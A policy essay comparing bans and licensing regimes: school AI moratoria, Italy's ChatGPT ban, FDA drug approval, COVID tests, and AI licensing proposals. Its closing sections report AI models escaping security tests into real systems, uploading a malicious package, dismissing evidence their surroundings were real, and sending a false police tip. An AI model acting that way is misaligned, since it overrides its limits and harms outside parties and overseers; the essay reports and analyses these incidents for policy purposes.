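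New York's rules are more careful than those of 2023. They allow technology that helps disabled students and English learners, as well as coding and robotics (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High school students may use AI in limited ways, such as learning how it works. Teachers may use approved tools to plan lessons and translate material, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel students in crisis (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). The rules forbid companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

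Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study, apart from industry-funded research, showing that AI benefits children in elementary and middle school (Fortune (2026)). He is close to right about chatbots that children use themselves, since the Nigerian students were older and tutors, not children, used the Stanford assistant. But the best evidence of harm also comes from older students, in this case Turkish students in grades 9 to 11. Los Angeles's moratorium covers those grades, but New York's does not.

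New York's moratorium bars AI tutors along with ordinary chatbots, so it would exclude the tutor that did no harm in Turkey. On present evidence little is lost, because the tutor did not improve exam results either. The larger weakness, as in 2023, is that schools control only what happens in the classroom, and a 13-year-old can still ask a chatbot to write an essay at home. If schools never show students how to practise with AI, students will know only the version that gives answers. Enforcement is also harder than in 2023, because companies have built AI into much of the ordinary software that schools use.

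It will be hard to learn from New York's year without AI in schools whether the technology matters, because the city introduced strict limits on screen time on the same day as the ban. Students in grades 3 to 5 may use their own devices for 30 minutes a day, and middle school students for 45. If test scores rise next spring, nobody will know whether fewer chatbots or less time on laptops caused the improvement. The city could still let a random selection of schools use a vetted AI tutor in the spring and compare their students' results with those at other schools.

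### The price of a short ban

If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the average GitHub developer lost a little over one working day's output to the Italian ban. Beginners lost more, and some were still behind a month later. Most other people probably lost little, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few depended on it. The same order today would do far more damage, since companies have built chatbots into their daily work.

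In return, Europeans got forms for objecting to the use of their data, which were still available long after ChatGPT came back. They would probably have got some of this anyway, because OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary a week before the order and other European regulators were asking similar questions. The ban most likely brought the changes forward by some months.

The Garante could also have set the same conditions and deadline while leaving ChatGPT available. OpenAI's conduct suggests this would have worked less well. The company met the conditions for ChatGPT's return within 17 days, but was still arguing about the information campaign months after the service was restored in Italy. The Garante's other means of pressure, the later fine, took a year and a half to impose, and a court overturned it.

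A short ban is most useful when a company can fix the problem in weeks and loses customers until it does. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI exactly what to change. A school system has no such leverage, since OpenAI and Google lose little when twelve-year-olds stop using their products in class. The benefit New York can get from its moratorium is time to find out which tools help children learn, but the current plan includes no experiment to test this.

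## Drug approval, from thalidomide to the virus tests of 2020

A ban like Italy's takes away a product that people already use, while licensing keeps a product off the market until a public authority approves it. Some people want governments to license AI models this way. American drug approval has the longest record to judge by. It spared thousands of children from thalidomide. But after Congress made it stricter in 1962, good medicines often reached British patients before American ones. In February 2020, emergency rules kept American laboratories from using their own coronavirus tests while the official test was faulty.

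### Frances Kelsey's refusal

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it without prescription as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The company's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked there for a month. She thought the application "too positive" to be true, as she recalls in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

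Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She distrusted the company's evidence, though she did not at first suspect birth defects. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that long-term users were suffering nerve damage. Grünenthal took thalidomide off the German market that November, and Merrell withdrew its application four months later.

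More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities caused by thalidomide, compared with about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad, but others got it from their own doctors. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians for supposed trials. About 20,000 patients took them, and doctors reported 624 as pregnant. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* attributes ten of the American births to these tablets. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental, and thousands of Americans were still taking it unknowingly when the Washington Post made Kelsey famous in July 1962, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

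The Thalidomide Society, a British charity, told The Independent that there could have been well over 16,000 American cases if Kelsey had given way. That is probably too high. Germany had more than 2,500 cases, and the United States had a little over four times as many births as West Germany, which suggests about 11,000 American cases at the German rate. But Germans could buy the drug for four years, while Americans would have had about one year before the German withdrawal if the FDA had cleared it in November 1960. A quarter of 11,000 is still more than 2,700 children.

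### The 1962 law

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought companies were selling dubious new medicines at high prices. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without the alarm over thalidomide.

The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. It also gave the agency control over human trials, and the new rules required patients' consent. The trial rules addressed a real failing, since Merrell had used "trials" to distribute an untested drug. But the FDA had already blocked the sale of thalidomide under the old law, and an effectiveness test would not have stopped the drug, which worked well as a sedative. People who defend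 the whole law by pointing to thalidomide credit it with a success of the older rules.

Applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The FDA correctly objected that the decline had begun before the law, since the number fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted.

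Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, had allowed for this with a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the model reproduced the fall from 63 to 27. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the 1960s. The actual number was lower by an average of 25, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. However, a model with three variables and 15 yearly observations can fit the past well and still be wrong about the future.

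Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. To find out, Peltzman looked at sales. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing bad drugs before 1962, he reasoned, demand for new drugs should have dropped once doctors had some experience of them. It hardly dropped in four years, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. His estimate for 1970 was:

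| Effect on patients | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Value of new drugs that never appeared | 300 to 400 lost |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | 50 lost |
| Less waste on ineffective drugs | Less than 50 to 75 gained |

The net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

The weak point in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors find out whether a drug works. Seidman argues that they learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and that the professional literature is too large for any doctor to master. Steady sales may show only that doctors kept believing in a drug. Peltzman's own check against expert opinion is also partial evidence against him. Reviewers for the American Medical Association had doubts about 16 of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of 94 introduced from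 1964 to 1970. Peltzman thought the difference deserved further investigation. He made a deliberately high estimate of the money wasted on the doubtful drugs and found that the waste cancelled about a third of the benefit of new drugs both before and after the law, so he concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing the number of new drugs.

Peltzman also left out combination pills, which mix existing ingredients. They made up most of the new products before 1962, and experts criticised many of them. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and judged about three in ten ineffective. The law therefore prevented more waste than he estimated. He was probably right that the law kept some good drugs from patients, but his figure for the net loss is too uncertain to rely on.

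### Wardell's comparison with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, which had also tightened its rules after thalidomide but less severely. For every new drug that reached Britain, 1.13 reached the United States in 1960 and 1961, and 0.52 did in 1966 to 1971, a drop of 54 percent relative to Britain. Peltzman's model gives a drop of 66 percent for the same years. The difference could mean that something besides the law was slowing research in both countries. Peltzman thought the American law was also holding back British companies, because they wanted to sell in both markets.

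Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. British doctors considered them important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. Britain had suffered somewhat more from side effects, but Wardell judged that it had gained more than it lost.

Critics of this "drug lag" met a hostile reception in Congress. At hearings in 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that some people with asthma could take when they could not tolerate propranolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its British maker withdrew the tablets in 1975. The delay had spared American patients a dangerous drug, though nobody at the FDA had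 known about this danger.

Bottlenecks within the FDA added to the lag caused by the law. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official had the power to block them, distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency began to clear such bottlenecks in 1970, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that matters had improved markedly. At the same hearings Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, admitted that some drugs sold only abroad would be an improvement for Americans, which the agency had denied the year before.

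The officials who sped up drug approval then had to answer to Congress for being too friendly to industry. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, said the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history on a failure to approve a drug.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies pay fees, and in return the FDA commits to deciding on applications by set deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimate that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. That limit assumes that the faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

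The years of life gained are converted from a dollar estimate, not counted from patients who lived longer. The economists used sales data to estimate that faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, then converted that value to years at a rate that works out to $100,000 per year of life. The patients' share was $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years at the same rate, which still exceeds the loss. The calculation leaves out drugs that did harm but stayed on the market.

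Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found 97 drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline. Fourteen percent of these later had severe safety problems, such as withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. The rate for 216 other drugs was 3 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Hurried decisions may explain the difference, but reviewers may also have taken longest over the drugs that were most dangerous to begin with. Carpenter said it was impossible to determine whether the deadlines had caused the problems.

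Together, the two studies suggest that faster reviews did more good than harm, and that slightly flexible deadlines might have worked even better.

### How strict should the test be?

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. The agency later approved it, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women. The drug was just as dangerous, but these diseases were much worse than the sleeplessness it was first sold to treat.

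The usual statistical standard takes no account of this. A company must normally design its trial so that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose choosing the pass mark and the size of the trial so as to make the expected harm as small as possible:

expected harm = (p₀ × N × c₁ × α) + (p₁ × N × c₂ × β) + harm during the trial

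- p₀ is the chance that the drug is useless and p₁ the chance that it works. They set both at one half.
- N is the number of people with the disease.
- c₁ is the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each patient, and c₂ is the harm to each patient of going without a drug that works. Both run from 0, for no harm, to 1, for death.
- α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a good one fails.

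A stricter pass mark lowers α and raises β. At the best pass mark, relaxing it slightly would add as much harm from approving useless drugs as it would remove from refusing good ones. A bigger trial lowers both α and β but takes longer, so the last term counts the patients who take a useless drug in the trial and everyone waiting for a good one.

An earlier version of the work, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives figures for 25 diseases. They estimated c₂ from American statistics on deaths and disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which then affected about 22,700 Americans, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which affected 3.7 million, most of them not very ill. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug. Putting these numbers into the formula, with the same trial size for both pass marks, gives the harm after the trial, in the equivalent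 of deaths:

| Disease and pass mark | Useless drugs that pass (α) | Good drugs that fail (β) | Harm from useless drugs | Harm from good drugs refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual | 2.5% | 19% | 20 | 1,540 | 1,560 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best | 27.9% | 1.2% | 220 | 100 | 320 |
| Prostate cancer, usual | 2.5% | 0.9% | 3,250 | 800 | 4,050 |
| Prostate cancer, best | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1,580 | 1,700 | 3,280 |

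For pancreatic cancer, the usual standard for approving drugs does about five times as much harm as the best one, nearly all of it by rejecting good drugs, but for prostate cancer it is slightly too lax.

The exact percentages depend on rough guesses. A toxic cancer drug can do far more harm than the 0.07 assumed. If the side effects were five times as bad, the best pass mark for pancreatic cancer, in a trial of the same size, would let through about 12 percent of useless drugs instead of 28. The assumption that half of all tested drugs work is even more doubtful, because companies would submit more hopeless ones if more than a quarter of them could pass. If only one drug in ten worked, the best figure would be about 8 percent. Both figures are well above 2.5 percent, so they still support an easier test for deadly diseases, but not one as lenient as 28 percent. The average for prostate cancer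 also includes men who are dying of it, for whom a stricter test would be a mistake.

The FDA has moved some way towards this kind of reasoning by drafting guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with a prior estimate of how likely a drug is to work. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues discuss the guidance in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026).

### February 2020

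The United States confirmed its first coronavirus case on 20 January 2020. On 4 February the health secretary, Alex Azar, allowed the FDA to issue emergency authorisations for tests, which require less evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA immediately authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

The emergency made the rules stricter for other laboratories. In normal times the FDA let certified hospital and university laboratories use their own tests without its approval. During the emergency it expected them to apply for authorisation first.

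The CDC sent its test kits to state and local laboratories in early February, and within days some laboratories could not get them to work properly. Kirsten St. George, a senior scientist at New York state's public health laboratory, had to send samples back to the CDC. This left the state "sort of blind", she told Whitehead (2023) in *The CDC works to overhaul lab operations after COVID test flop*. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, later found that the CDC had no written procedures for developing a test kit, gave the lead laboratory few resources and had no agency-wide quality system (*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure*, 2023).

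The HHS Office of Inspector General's review of the FDA, *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), found that many laboratories could not use the CDC test for weeks, while the FDA had authorised no other. The FDA had expected the CDC to meet the country's early needs, as it had in past outbreaks. The FDA dealt mainly with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories using the tests, so it was slow to notice how few laboratories could test.

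Helen Chu's research team in Seattle already had thousands of nose swabs from a flu study and wanted to check them for the new virus. Officials refused, partly because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had not agreed to the test. The team went ahead on 25 February and found the virus in a teenager who had not been abroad. By the end of the month, the FDA had told laboratories that they could leave out the faulty part of the CDC kit (Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a cost*). On 29 February it let certified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorisation.

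The rule can therefore account for at most 25 days of delay, from 4 to 29 February. The real figure is probably nearer two weeks, since laboratories also needed time to build tests and scarce virus samples to check them against. The rule would have done much less damage if the CDC's kit had worked, and other laboratories could have made up for the faulty kit if the rule had not existed, so the blame cannot be divided into fixed shares. The rule also does not explain why so few Americans could get tested in March, when laboratories were short of swabs and chemicals. Until 27 February, CDC guidance had limited testing mostly to people who had been to China or had contact with a known case, so even a working test would have missed many infections. For the same reason, nobody can say how many deaths a faster start would have prevented.

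South Korea's experience shows that emergency licensing itself did not cause the delay. Its government also required authorisation, but in late January it asked private companies to develop tests. It authorised the first on the same day that the FDA authorised the CDC's, and a second company's test eight days later, so the country did not depend on a single kit.

The FDA then went too far the other way. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus, without reviewing them. Bad tests reached the market, and in May the agency began to require applications again. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that skipping review gets tests out faster but lets in faulty ones. MedTech Dive reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA define its policy for allowing tests without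 authorisation. Such a policy could let certified laboratories use their own tests as soon as an emergency starts, while the FDA still reviewed test kits before companies could sell them.

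## Licences and government approval for AI models

The FDA has had legal power to hold back drugs since 1938. No American law yet gives an agency the same power over AI models, although officials held back several models in 2026 and Congress is considering bills that would let the government block a release. China requires companies to register public chatbots before launch. The European Union mostly sets rules that companies must follow without needing prior approval. A short review of the most capable models, with published rules and a deadline, would probably do more good than harm. But requiring a licence for release would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins by AI models, because they happened while companies were still testing.

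### Registration in China

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to register any service that could influence public opinion. They apply to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office. Research, internal tools, and services offered only abroad are exempt. The rules set no deadline for a decision, which usually takes months, and provide no special appeal process.

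A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. The company tests its model on sample questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. But many of the forbidden subjects are political, so a chatbot can pass even if it won't discuss an overthrow of the government, which most other countries would consider a fault.

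China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year alone, so registration has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots. The count excludes services that companies never submitted and foreign ones, such as ChatGPT, that Chinese users cannot legally get.

### Duties instead of permission in Europe

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for ordinary products cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams. Before selling such a system, the maker must test it, document it and register it in an EU database. For most of these uses the maker checks its own compliance, but an outside body checks AI in products that already needed an inspection, including many medical devices.

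The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. They were postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay spared companies the cost of guessing what the standards would require, but job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection from badly tested hiring tools.

The duties on general-purpose models went ahead. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. It does not need approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

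### The American order and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

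An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and critics began to call the voluntary system a de facto licence. The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but started with a small group of partners instead. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration approved these customers, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes only sharing their names with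 the government.

The review ran through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and involved the commerce and treasury secretaries. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days late (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). Before the preview, OpenAI had judged that Sol fell below the company's threshold for critical hacking risk. A public list of the changes would show whether the review had prevented any harm.

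OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making such reviews routine, arguing that they keep the best tools from everyone, including security teams. The company was defending its own sales, but security professionals made the same complaint about Fable 5.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A company that wants to plan a launch has to ask officials what the rules are.

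### The bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version's duties depended on the developer's size and included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

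Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two proposals from the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two other drafts would give the government less power, or leave its extent open:

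| Proposal | Before release | Who tests | Who can block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval | Independent organisations | Commerce regulator | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Model must meet federal standards, even for use inside the company | Government staff inside companies | Commerce secretary | Stronger ones stay |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, without binding federal standards | Independent organisations | Commerce regulator | Stronger ones stay |
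| Senate draft (September) | Duty to design against catastrophe | In dispute | Government, subject to challenge in federal court | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | No licence | Evaluators, who need no licence | Government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

The Senate draft came from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of it. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was weaker than the main bill. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after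 a safety backlash* (2026).

The drafts differ most in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act bars developers from releasing a model without approval, so they must supply the evidence, while Anthropic's draft puts that burden on the government. Officials could hardly have shown a court that Amazon's finding about Fable 5 made a catastrophe imminent, so Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented that false alarm. It would also keep officials from acting in a real emergency if proof of the danger took weeks to collect.

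A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in cases such as a loss of control and fine a company that refused up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

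None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Trump has called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

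### What a delay costs

A waiting period for every new model costs users less than it first seems to, because the wait does not accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models are worth $200 billion a year to Americans and that better models double this value every year. If a government holds every model for 30 days, users always have what they would otherwise have had 30 days earlier, which is worth 5.5 percent less. The developer can train its next model in the meantime. The last column below shows how far a review would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster to be worth the wait:

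| Wait for each model | Value lost | Cost a year | Cut in the yearly chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 2.4% | $5 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| 30 days | 5.5% | $11 billion | 1.1 points |
| 90 days | 15.7% | $31 billion | 3.1 points |
| One year | 50% | $100 billion | 10 points |

If the value quadrupled each year, a 30-day wait would cost 10.8 percent. The faster AI improves, the more a fixed wait costs, though faster improvement may also make new models more dangerous. A year-long review, which is normal for a new drug, would need an enormous safety benefit to justify it, while a month is much easier to justify. This calculation leaves out revenue that a developer would have spent on the next model and the model's benefits to people who never pay for it.

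### Lost apps and late products in Europe

Nobody has measured what an AI licence costs, since only China has had one for long. The closest good evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. It requires no licence, but it imposes fixed costs on anyone who handles personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the law and that the number of new apps fell by half.

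Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so a simple count exaggerates the loss. But developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, and halving the number of launches also removes some future successes. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to launch them, the economists estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to users by about a third. The estimate does not count the value of better privacy. Nearly all apps were available in Europe, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison, so the result also depends on how well the researchers separated the law's effects from those of Google's own clean-ups of its store.

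AI products have also reached Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but to the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked questions. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached Europe about 11 weeks after its American launch. Meta's assistant arrived about 18 months after its American launch, and Meta blamed privacy regulators who had objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training.

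The dates of these delays are known, but the delays are hard to interpret because they mostly came from privacy law, not the AI Act, and a company may launch in one market first for reasons other than regulation. The two shorter delays probably did Europeans only modest harm, since they could use ChatGPT while they waited.

### Large companies and their rivals

A licence can protect the companies it is supposed to control. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The smaller company may give up, leaving the larger one with one fewer rival.

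The GDPR provides some evidence for this too. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the change disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

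Training a frontier model already costs far more than applying for a licence is likely to, so a licence requirement that covered only frontier models would exclude few companies that could otherwise compete. But limiting the requirement to those models is difficult. A fixed threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ calculations used in training, covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that moves with the best models avoids this, but a company cannot be sure in advance whether its model will cross it.

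*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. A start-up would be exempt whatever it built. This is the best answer to the complaint that licensing protects incumbents, but it could miss dangerous models from small companies, which can now produce a capable model cheaply by distilling a larger one. An exemption for small developers should therefore depend on a quick test for the most dangerous abilities, which the government could run free of charge.

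### Models outside the system

Users who cannot get a licensed model may turn to an unlicensed one. An American licensing rule cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. If people would otherwise have used a safer American model, the harm from the Chinese one should be counted among the effects of the rule.

The effect of a government review depends on its length. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. After a 30-day review, the American model would still arrive first. After a year-long review, Americans could choose between an approved model and a newer foreign one that no American official had checked, and criminals would already have the foreign one.

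The problem is worst for American open-weight models. The case for careful review is strongest for them because nobody can recall them after release, but they also have the closest foreign substitutes. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is already available, refusing to approve an American one prevents little harm. Reviewers should therefore assess how much risk a new model adds beyond the models people can already download, instead of how dangerous it is on its own.

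### Officials who choose the winners

The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials can use their licensing power over a company for other purposes. It says that under secret rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a rival's went on sale. It also cites the Trump administration's fight with Anthropic over military contracts and its order against "woke AI" as reasons to expect abuse.

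The two examples are hypothetical, and the think tank opposes this administration on most things, but its criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. The same officials who were in a legal dispute with Anthropic could decide whether its models stayed on sale. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether those officials treated Anthropic like its competitors, so even a fair decision would look suspicious. China's registration system shows how far political control can go once a government uses approval to regulate what models say.

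The think tank nevertheless wants the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the restriction. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise concludes that Congress should replace the government's improvised use of older powers, which give affected companies no due process. By this argument, a licensing law could reduce the harm officials can already do without one.

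### Test models in real systems

The strongest evidence in favour of government control came from AI companies' own laboratories. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call reported that the agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability.

Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were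 real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal this. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but the police complained that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported the tip.

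The known damage was small, and companies disclosed most of the cases themselves, but the cases still support the claim that a developer can lose control of a model without noticing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the cases in September when they asked for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They argued that tests run by the industry were not enough.

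A licence for release would not have prevented the models' escapes, however, because they happened during the kind of testing that a licence would require. If each model had to pass hacking tests run by the developer, an auditor and an agency, there would be more test sites to misconfigure. A more useful rule would make a company show that a test network has no route to the internet before it runs a model there. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest, because its tests would begin before a company used a model internally. But Hashim and colleagues, who favour the bill, note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

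### OpenAI's pause and the limits of promises

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

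Opponents of licensing can point out that OpenAI acted within weeks and without a law, while Congress was still debating, and that its new reviews are in effect a private licensing system. But the pause applied only to OpenAI. A company that stops for 11 days falls behind competitors that keep going, so the next company to find a fault has a reason to fix it quietly. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. A common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least among American companies.

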